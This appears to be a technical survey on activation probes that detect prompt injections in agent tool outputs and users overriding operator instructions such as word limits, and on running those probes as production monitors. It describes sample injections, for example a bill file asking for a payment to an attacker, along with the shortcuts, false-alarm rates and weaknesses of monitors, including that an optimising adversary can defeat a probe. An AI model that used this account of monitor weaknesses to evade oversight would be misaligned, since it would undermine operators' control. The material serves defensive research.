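| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe mostly detected a banner with text in it. It ranked malicious instructions somewhat above harmless ones, so it may also have picked up a little of the meaning. With 20 test recordings and only five different harmless instructions, it is hard to tell how much. The 95% interval around 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647.

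Li and colleagues also hid instructions in the page's text and in tool results. There the probe reached only 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier given four numbers and no activations scored a perfect 1.000. One of those numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean step by construction. Nobody could deploy this baseline, because a real monitor has no clean version to compare with, but it shows that a classifier can pass the test without detecting anything malicious.

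### Clean twins and harmless look-alikes

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) is the most thorough study of this problem. It covers injections in tool results rather than user text, and its labels mark whether the agent has just read an injection, not whether the agent obeys it. Kale and Vishwanath ran six open models on AgentDojo, collected about 23,000 runs per model, and trained probes with the method of Dong and colleagues.

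In the standard data, every run contains an attack. The positives are the moments right after the agent has read the injection, and the negatives are the other moments of the same runs. Injections tend to arrive at predictable steps and make the tool output longer. Kale and Vishwanath therefore fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation, such as the step number, and three describing the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that appeared in training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. Position alone gave 0.80 to 0.86. The probes, which used thousands of activation components, reached 0.97 to 1.00.

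They then built comparisons at a fixed moment. In one task the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent opens the file. In the attack, the file contains a formatted block, signed with the user's name, that asks for a transfer to the attacker's account. Four variants change only what is in that slot:

- The clean twin is the same moment with the ordinary bill.
- The harmless look-alike keeps the formatted block but replaces the request with a notice that a meeting has moved.
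- The harmless instruction is a plain sentence for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The plain-text attack keeps the attacker's request and drops the formatting, so a monitor should flag it.

The seven numbers fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins. The standard probes still ranked attacks above their twins with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications, so they had learned something about the injection. But they flagged nearly every input at the default threshold of 0.5.

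The remedy was to add matched negatives, harmless examples that equal a positive one in everything except the property to be detected. Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins, look-alikes and all the other moments from clean runs as negatives, and plain-text attacks as positives. No probe trained on harmless instructions. These are the median shares flagged at a threshold of 0.5:

| Test case | Standard, seen applications | Matched, seen applications | Standard, new applications | Matched, new applications |
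|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The matched probes also used a more strongly regularised classifier, which explains part of the improvement. That classifier flagged 59% of twins and 95% of look-alikes in seen applications when trained on the standard data. The new data therefore account for the drop from 59% to 17% on twins and for almost all of the drop on look-alikes.

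Each type of negative mainly fixed its own shortcut. In a separate comparison in seen applications, adding only clean twins reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left those on look-alikes at 89%. Adding only look-alikes lowered false alarms to 12% on look-alikes but only to 37% on twins. The clean data helped because it came from the same moments as the attacks. Adding as many clean moments from other positions in the conversation still left 45% of twins flagged.

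Training on matched data only partly fixed the formatting problem for other attack formats. Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two such formats, which the probe had seen only in attacks. In applications seen in training, the probe flagged 49% of these notices, down from 92% without the matched data.

Results in new applications were mixed. Kale and Vishwanath set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of clean twins and measured the share of attacks it detected. Matched training raised that share from 78% to 96% for Qwen3-8B and from 30% to 82% for Gemma-4-31B. It made no difference for gpt-oss-20b, slightly lowered the share for two Nemotron models, and left Qwen3.5-9B at only 31%.

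For attacks that the agent obeyed, the threshold mattered more than the training data. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the matched probe caught a median 82% of successful attacks in new applications, and the standard probe caught 80%. When it was set on the new application's own normal outputs, the standard probe caught 87% and the matched probe 74%. A threshold this strict is above the scores of most clean twins, so the shortcut does little harm there. It would do more harm in an application whose normal traffic contained many look-alikes.

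Matching the negatives doesn't prove that the activations are needed, either. After training on the matched data, a classifier that counted words and word pairs in the latest tool output reached an AUROC of 0.99 against clean twins in seen applications, compared with 0.98 for the probe. AgentDojo uses one attacker account per application, so both may have partly learned to recognise an account number or an email address. In new applications, where those strings differ, the word-count classifier still ranked attacks well but flagged none of the plain-text attacks at a threshold of 0.5.

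### Larger training sets and unfamiliar data sets

Dong and colleagues had responded to Li and colleagues before Kale and Vishwanath's study appeared. They pointed out that Li and colleagues used only 80 recordings, and that a probe trained on so little data can easily fit chance patterns in its training set. They measured shortcuts by the gap between a probe's AUROC on its training data and its AUROC on their strictest test of unfamiliar conversations. The gap was wide with few examples and narrowed as the training set grew, while the AUROC on the strictest test rose from 0.909 with 256 examples to more than 0.97.

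This is good evidence against shortcuts that exist only in the training data, such as the wording of one attack template. It can't rule out a shortcut that the training and test data share. In the calculation at the start of this section, more data would only make the estimates of the probe's weights, 1 and 3, more precise, and the gap would vanish while the probe still read mostly length. We know this happens in practice because Kale and Vishwanath's seven numbers score at least 0.91 in applications where every tool and task is new. Dong and colleagues also tested their probe on two other benchmarks, where it reached 0.965. That is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how well the seven numbers do on those benchmarks.

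A stricter test leaves out an entire data set. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gathered 105,000 prompts from 18 public collections, covering harmful requests and jailbreaks typed by users, injections in third-party text, and benign prompts. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test sets both draw on all the collections. Fomin then trained the probe on all collections but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

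The average hides large differences. Probes that had never seen the InjecAgent collection detected 98.9% of its attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

One reason for the fall is that six of the collections contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so the source often determines the label. The source is also easy to identify, since a linear classifier on the same activations did so correctly 89.1% of the time. But this doesn't explain the whole fall, because the gap was 12.5 points on five collections that contain both kinds of prompt.

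To find individual shortcuts, Fomin trained probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder and compared each feature's weight w_j with its weight when data set i was left out:

r_j = min_i (w_j^(−i) / w_j)

A feature with r_j near 1 keeps its weight whichever data set is left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had r_j below 0.5. Removing all 14 changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated for them, and Fomin doesn't claim that the 14 cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions that best identify the source from the raw activations made the probe slightly worse on average. Its accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one collection and fell by 34.4 on another. Information about the source evidently overlaps with information about attacks, so one can't just subtract the shortcut. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

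Two other things could contribute to the fall. A collection may contain attacks of a new kind, which would be hard to detect even for a probe that uses no shortcuts. The pooled AUROC also compares scores from many separately trained probes, so if one probe gives higher scores overall, the pooled figure can drop even if each probe ranks its own prompts well.

Public safety datasets can also be too easy. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports that in many of them the words alone give away the label, and that on some a probe is already near its best score with 32 labels. Wu and Wei built six larger datasets from minimal pairs, which are two examples that share all their text except the part that decides the label. In one pair, the first question is which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the second replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". In their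 prompt injection dataset, both members of a pair sit inside the same injected document, so a probe can't use the document's formatting to tell them apart.

On these sets, Wu and Wei measured the error E = 1 − AUROC for models with N billion parameters and D training labels. For true and false statements, with a probe that reads every layer and token of Qwen2.5 models, the error followed

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

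E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

The upper line is the floor that a model of a given size reaches with unlimited labels. For N = 7, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.68 with 1,000 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with 100,000. Dong and colleagues' probe passed 0.90 on AgentDojo with far less data. The tasks, models and probes differ, but a test without easy cues probably needs more labels.

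Scaling laws fitted on smaller models predicted the error of the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. The test data were built by the same recipe as the training data, so this result shows generalisation across model sizes but not how well a probe will do on conversations from another source. Minimal pairs can also contain cues that reveal the answer. In the statements about people's given names, the spelling reveals many answers, and a classifier that exploits such cues reaches an AUROC of 0.85.

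### Typing errors

A typo should hardly change a probe's score, because someone who types "write at laest 100 words" wants the same thing as someone who spells it correctly. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested this on text from users. Their probe on Llama-3.1-8B separated malicious messages from benign ones, using the activation at the token that ends the user's message.

David and colleagues added an average of 3.3 small errors to each message, such as a letter from a neighbouring key or a full stop in place of a question mark. With a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The errors were concentrated near the end of the message, where they hurt this probe most. David and colleagues don't claim that real users make exactly this mixture of errors.

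A wrong letter rotates the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average in all three models examined, but less than 15% of the effect remains about ten tokens later. A more flexible classifier at the same token lost just as much, so the problem was the probe's position rather than its linearity.

Training on messages with errors brought detection back to 93.8%. David and colleagues got better results by reading the activation further from the user's message. They appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, took the activation at its end, and discarded the text before the model answered. Detection was then 98.7% on messages with errors and 99.3% on messages without. Abdelnabi and colleagues' eliciting prompt, which ends every input with the same words, may give similar protection.

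The probes for system–user conflicts mostly read the last prompt token, which comes a few template tokens after the user's final word. Typos should therefore affect them somewhat less, though nobody has measured this. When a language model compared answers to messages with and without typos, it judged them equivalent in 82% to 96% of cases, depending on the model tested and the kind of message. The rest differed in substance, so a typo could occasionally change whether the user's demand overrides the instruction. A researcher who adds typos to a test should run the model again and count the words in the new answer instead of copying the old label.

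### A matched test for system–user overrides

The same approach works for the 20-word limit. In the positive case, the user demands at least 100 words without permission, and the four-condition comparison confirms that the demand overrode the limit. Four kinds of negative share most of this:

| Case | System prompt | User's message | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 20-word limit | Demands 100 words | Long |
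| No limit | Neutral sentence of the same length | Demands 100 words | Long |
| Quotation | 20-word limit | Quotes the demand without making it | Short |
| Permission | 20-word limit unless the user asks for more | Demands 100 words | Long |
| Resistance | 20-word limit | Demands 100 words | Short |

For the quotation, the user might write: "Last week's worksheet said 'write at least 100 words', but this one has no such rule. Explain how a bicycle stays upright." If the model writes a long answer anyway, the researcher should check whether the quotation caused it. If it did, the conversation is a real override and should be labeled as a positive example.

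The next table gives the AUROC of the override case against each negative for idealised probes that each read one thing perfectly:

| What the probe reads | No limit | Quotation | Permission | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words "at least 100 words" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A request for a long answer | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A request that clashes with a length limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
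| A long answer to come | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Any override, permitted or not | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Unauthorised override | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The case with no length limit rules out a probe that reacts to every request for length or every long answer. The case where the demand is only quoted rules out a probe that matches its wording. The case where the operator lets users change the limit rules out a probe that ignores the operator's permissions, though an operator who wants to detect every override, permitted or not, would count those conversations as positives. The case where the model keeps to the limit despite the user's demand rules out a presence probe.

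These comparisons need separate scores. With equal numbers of all four negatives, a probe that only detects an upcoming long answer would have a pooled AUROC of 0.75, and one that is insensitive to permission would have 0.875. Either could be mistaken for a decent but imperfect override detector.

The prompts must also match on the features that misled the injection probes. Overrides should occur equally often in short and long conversations, with neutral sentences added to even out any difference in length. A classifier given only the number of turns and the message lengths should then score about 0.5 against every negative. Half of the data should swap the two demands so that an override produces a short answer. A probe that detects the length of the coming answer will then rank these cases in the wrong order.

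Only the negative examples contain a permission such as "unless the user asks for more", so the probe could learn to detect that wording instead of the override. Some positive examples should therefore include an exception that doesn't apply, such as "unless the user asks about safety".

Conversations in which the model resists the user's demand are the hardest to match with overridden ones. If the model always chooses the most probable token, identical prompts produce identical answers, so the prompts of an overridden and a resisted conversation must differ. If "ignore the limit" usually succeeds and "could you perhaps" usually fails, the probe can learn to detect politeness instead of the override. To prevent this, the researcher can generate many conversations and keep equal numbers of overridden and resisted ones for each wording of the demand and for each task. Combinations of wording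 and task could still predict the outcome, for example if a polite request works for bicycles but not for taxes. The right baseline is therefore a classifier that reads the full prompt but no activations, which is stricter than the metadata baseline of Balp-Straffon and colleagues. The difference in performance between the probe and this classifier estimates what the activations add.

The training data should contain all four kinds of negative example, because in Kale and Vishwanath's experiment each kind reduced the probe's reliance on one shortcut but had little effect on the others. Some wordings, tasks and forms of quotation should appear only in the test set.

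The probe could also be tested on conflicts from a different source. Geng and colleagues, *IHEval*, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues each have their own collection of conflicts between system prompts and users, so a researcher could train the probe on two collections and test it on the third. But the collections also cover instructions other than length, and Heo and colleagues' probes failed on new kinds of instruction even without a conflict. It would be best to start with the length conflicts in each collection, so that a failure caused by the new source isn't confused with one caused by a new kind of instruction. It would also be best to relabel them all by running the monitored model, since a demand that overrides the limit in one model may fail in another.

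## Running such a probe as a monitor

A probe could pass every matched comparison and still raise mostly false alarms on live traffic, because unauthorised overrides may be rare there.

### When overrides are rare

Suppose an operator has 100,000 conversations, and in 100 of them the user overrides the 20-word limit without permission. The probe catches 90% of these and flags 1% of the others. That makes 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 90 / 1,089, or about 8%, of the alarms are real. This share is the monitor's precision. If π is the share of conversations with an unauthorised override, r the share of those that the probe catches and f the share of other conversations that it flags, then

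precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Catching every override would raise the precision only to 9%, while halving the false alarm rate f would raise it to 15%. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that f is that low, the operator would need about 3,300 harmless conversations with no false alarms, since the upper end of the confidence interval is about 3/n when a probe raises none on n harmless conversations.

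A probe that catches 90% of overrides with a 1% false alarm rate is very good. It would need an AUROC of about 0.995 if scores for overrides and non-overrides were normally distributed with the same spread. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97. If it made errors on 3% of each group and one in 1,000 conversations contained an override, about 3% of its alarms would be real. They tested it only on conflicts, which most ordinary conversations don't contain, so its false alarm rate on live traffic could be lower. It could also be higher if the probe relies on shortcuts.

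The result depends heavily on π. If users overrode the limit in 5% of conversations, 83% of the first probe's alarms would be real. Having only 8% of alarms be real may be fine if an alarm just inserts a reminder, as in the defence of Dong and colleagues. If an alarm blocks the answer, 11 users lose a legitimate answer for every override the monitor stops.

### A cheap probe followed by a slower check

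The operator can send flagged conversations to a second check, such as a language model that reads the system prompt, the conversation and the answer. Suppose this check confirms 95% of real overrides and wrongly confirms 2% of harmless conversations, whether or not the probe flagged them. For the same 100,000 conversations, the options compare like this:

| Monitor | Conversations checked | Overrides caught | False alarms | Precision |
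|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, flagging 1% | 0 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Check alone | 100,000 | 95 | 1,998 | 5% |
| Probe flagging 1%, then check | 1,089 | 86 | 20 | 81% |
| Probe flagging 5%, then check | 5,093 | 93 | 100 | 48% |

The last row assumes that the lower threshold lets the probe catch 98% of overrides. The check alone is less precise than the probe alone, but the combination is far more precise than either because a false alarm requires both to be wrong. Precision improves this much only if their errors are mostly independent. If quoted demands cause false positives in both the probe and the language model, the check removes few of those false alarms.

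Some evidence suggests that probes suit this role. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on attempts to get Anthropic's models to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The scores of a probe and a separate language model classifier were less correlated than the scores of two such classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a two-stage system without a probe. A small language model read all traffic and passed about 10% to a larger one. The small model accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it read everything. They then replaced it with a linear probe on activations that the protected model already computes. They estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. The new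 system cost about an eighth as much as the old one.

For a month, Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where a system scores conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. So roughly one escalated exchange in 110 would have ended in a refusal. The second stage also reuses the probe's score. If z is a classifier's output before the sigmoid, the final score is

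z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind tried a different rule for requests to help with cyberattacks. Prompts with low probe scores go through, those with high scores are flagged immediately, and only those in between go to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone. A combination of the two could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the error bars were wide. This rule avoids language-model checks on the clearest attacks, but a monitor for rare overrides would need a very strict upper threshold, since nothing reviews the alarms above it. Google DeepMind chose its thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

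### Before or during the answer

Reading the probe at the last prompt token gives one score per turn, early enough to intervene before the model starts its answer. It can't detect a choice the model makes later. For example, a reasoning model might restate the 20-word limit at the start of its chain of thought and conclude a thousand tokens later that the user's demand takes priority.

Reading the activations at every token covers those later choices but creates many more opportunities for false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per token and independent errors, 63% of harmless 1,000-token answers would contain at least one false alarm. Errors at neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but a threshold chosen for a single position would still produce too many false alarms.

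Cunningham and colleagues reduced isolated false alarms by averaging the probe's output over 16 consecutive tokens during training:

z̄_t = (1/16) × Σ_(k=0..15) (w·h_(t−k) + b)

In operation they use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number per conversation.

Their labels apply to whole exchanges, which creates a second problem. Two answers might both begin "A bicycle stays upright because", one stopping within 20 words and the other running to 120. If every token counts equally in training, the probe has to give the long answer a high score from its first word, when there may be nothing to detect yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's loss by

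w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores. A token with a low score hardly counts, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless and raise its score later. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, so training penalises it heavily. In their tests, the averaging and the weighting each made fewer attacks succeed, and using both worked best. However, this loss does not reward early alarms. An operator who wants to stop an override before the user reads it would have to measure how late the alarms come.

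Another way to gain time is to hold the answer back. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a system that pauses the text going to the user when a classifier on the model's activations flags that harmful content may be coming. The system then runs a separate check and either blocks the answer or resumes it. If the first classifier raises a false alarm, the user gets a short wait instead of a refusal.

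### Long prompts and many turns

If a probe has a false alarm rate of 1% per turn and its errors are independent, it will flag 14% of harmless 15-turn conversations. If one in 1,000 conversations contains an override and the probe catches 90% of these, less than 1% of flagged conversations would contain one. The operator should therefore set the threshold using whole conversations of realistic length. Gao found a similar problem with injected tool results when the unit was ten attempts instead of one.

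How a probe combines scores from many tokens also matters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested this on long prompts, most of them filled with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, and on conversations that became malicious over several turns. The harmless conversations used for comparison also discussed security.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
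|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores over the whole prompt dilutes the signal from a short attack, while taking the highest running average lets one suspicious passage trigger an alarm. The attention probe learns which tokens in each window to weight most heavily, and it performed well on long prompts without being trained on any. It missed 9% of short attacks and a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn attacks.

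Overrides can build up over several turns. A user might ask for "one more sentence" five times without ever asking for 100 words. OpenAI describes a related problem with a long-running agent, whose steps could each look acceptable while together leading to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused the agent's internal deployment and rebuilt the safeguards to monitor the whole sequence.

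An activation delta can also miss an override that continues from an earlier turn. If the model drops the limit in turn 2 and keeps writing long answers in turn 3, the activations before turn 3 already reflect the override, so there may be little change to detect. A monitor that uses deltas should compare each turn with the same conversation without the user's demands for length, rather than with the previous turn.

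It also needs to know which instructions are in force at each turn. Suppose the system prompt reads "answer in at most 20 words unless the user asks for more":

| Turn | User's message | Limit for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why does a bicycle stay upright? | 20 words |
| 2 | Explain gears, in at least 100 words this time. | None |
| 3 | What about tricycles? | 20 words |
| 4 | Give me long answers from now on. How do brakes work? | None |
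| 5 | Go back to short ones. What is a derailleur? | 20 words |

A long answer is fine in turns 2 and 4. In turn 3, a long answer caused by the request in turn 2 would be an unauthorised override, because that request covered only one answer. So the monitor has to recompute Kariyappa and Suh's active set at every turn, using a rule for how long each change lasts and a record of who made it. A language model could keep this record, but if it wrongly stored turn 2 as a permanent change, the monitor would not flag any long answer until someone corrected the record.

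### Permission comes from outside the score

In some products, no probe could determine whether the user had permission to override an instruction. Suppose paying customers may ask for longer answers, and the operator stores each customer's status in a database but doesn't put it in the prompt. If a paying customer and a non-paying customer type the same words, the model receives the same tokens and computes the same activations, up to rounding, but only the paying customer's override is authorised. Any probe would have an AUROC of 0.5 on such pairs.

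OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.6 include real cases of this kind. Its safeguards restrict help with large-scale searches for software vulnerabilities, but verified security researchers can get more of that help through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous requests. So the correct response to a request depends partly on facts about the account.

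A monitor that ignores permission would also raise many unnecessary alarms. Suppose that, besides the 100 unauthorised overrides, 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations contain an authorised one, and the probe flags 90% of both. The authorised overrides add 1,800 alarms, and precision falls from 8% to 3%. If a program looks up the user's permission before the monitor raises an alarm, it can suppress those 1,800.

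To make this possible, the operator has to write the policy in a form the program can use. The policy should state who may change each instruction, within what bounds and for how long. For the 20-word limit, an entry might read "paying users, up to 300 words, current conversation". A program can apply this entry directly, but a rule like "stay on the subject of banking unless the customer has a good reason" would need a language model or a person to judge the reason.

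The monitor should also use the same policy as the model. OpenAI trains its models to follow a developer's rules on when to ask the user before acting, and for GPT-5.6 it places these rules in the system message. If an operator relaxes one of these rules in the prompt but forgets to update the monitor, the monitor will flag the model's correct behaviour.

### What companies use activation probes for

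AI companies already run activation probes on a large scale, but the systems that they describe look for other things:

| System | What it looks for | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Constitutional Classifiers++ | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The exchange, while the model answers |
| Google DeepMind, probes for Gemini | Requests for help with cyberattacks | The prompt |
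| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Signs of harmful biological, chemical or cybersecurity content | Activations while the model answers |
| OpenAI, internal training and evaluation | Unauthorised access, data theft, destructive acts and attempts to defeat safeguards | Every token that the model writes |

These systems are designed to detect harmful content and dangerous actions, which the AI company defines once for all its customers. None is designed to detect a user overriding an operator's instruction, which would require handling different instructions for each operator. Heo and colleagues' results suggest that a probe trained on one set of instructions may fail on another. High accuracy at detecting weapons questions is therefore little evidence that the same method would detect a broken word limit.

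Deployed systems show that companies can run probes continuously and combine them with slower checks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an internal system that passes suspicious activity from activation classifiers to automated investigators that use increasing amounts of computation. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. If the activity seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. A linear probe needs only a tiny fraction of that, so the investigators presumably use most of it.

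An operator who receives an alarm would also like to know what caused it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a tool that turns activations into readable text, which could in principle identify the instruction that the model is following. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their output is better used to help a reviewer investigate an alarm than to decide whether to block an answer.

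Probes have a similar limit: someone who can optimise inputs against a probe can defeat it, so an operator shouldn't rely on one alone.

### Serving costs and access

Research code usually processes one conversation at a time, but a commercial server handles many together. One step might process five prompt tokens for one user and one answer token for another, stacked as six rows of numbers. The next step may contain different users in a different order, so a monitor that matches rows to the wrong conversations could attribute one user's override to another. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that identifies each row's conversation and token position. If the server has already processed c tokens of a conversation, that conversation's first new row has position c, counting from zero, the next has c + 1, and so on.

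The library also has to read the right vector. In vLLM, each layer of a Llama model returns its feed-forward output separately from the rest of the residual stream, and the next layer adds them. The probe was trained on the sum, so saving only the feed-forward output would give it the wrong input. Undercurrent therefore adds the two itself. In a test on two tiny models, its readings in vLLM matched those from Hugging Face's software to within a relative error of 0.1%.

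An operator can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe can stop the answer, but the server may have to wait for it. The operator sets a time limit and decides whether the answer continues or stops when the probe exceeds it. In vLLM, such a wait holds up every conversation in the batch, and the answer continues for at least one more token after a stop signal. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model without delaying it, but it can fall behind. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that needed about twice as long per token as the model. It missed about half of the readings when the library was allowed to discard them, and the model's speed fell by 53% when the probe had to process them all.

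An inline linear probe that takes a single reading at the last prompt token should add little delay, but the published measurements can't confirm this for a large model. Khatri measured GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on a laptop processor. Eight small neural network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7%. The model runs much faster on a graphics processor, so the same delay would be a larger share of the total time, and Khatri makes no claim about that case. The vLLM version is also experimental. It has been validated only with a single worker process and requires the operator to turn off CUDA graphs, a common way of speeding up the model.

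Running the probe requires access to the model's activations. An operator that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers has this access, but one that only exchanges text with a provider would need the provider to run the probe and return the score. The operator would also have to give the provider its policy or apply the policy to the score itself.

A new model needs a new probe. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ, and Khatri warns that a new checkpoint or prompt template can degrade an existing probe. For a probe that detects overrides, the operator also has to relabel the training data by running the new model. Each label requires at least one answer with the user's demand and one without it, so 10,000 labels require at least 20,000 answers.
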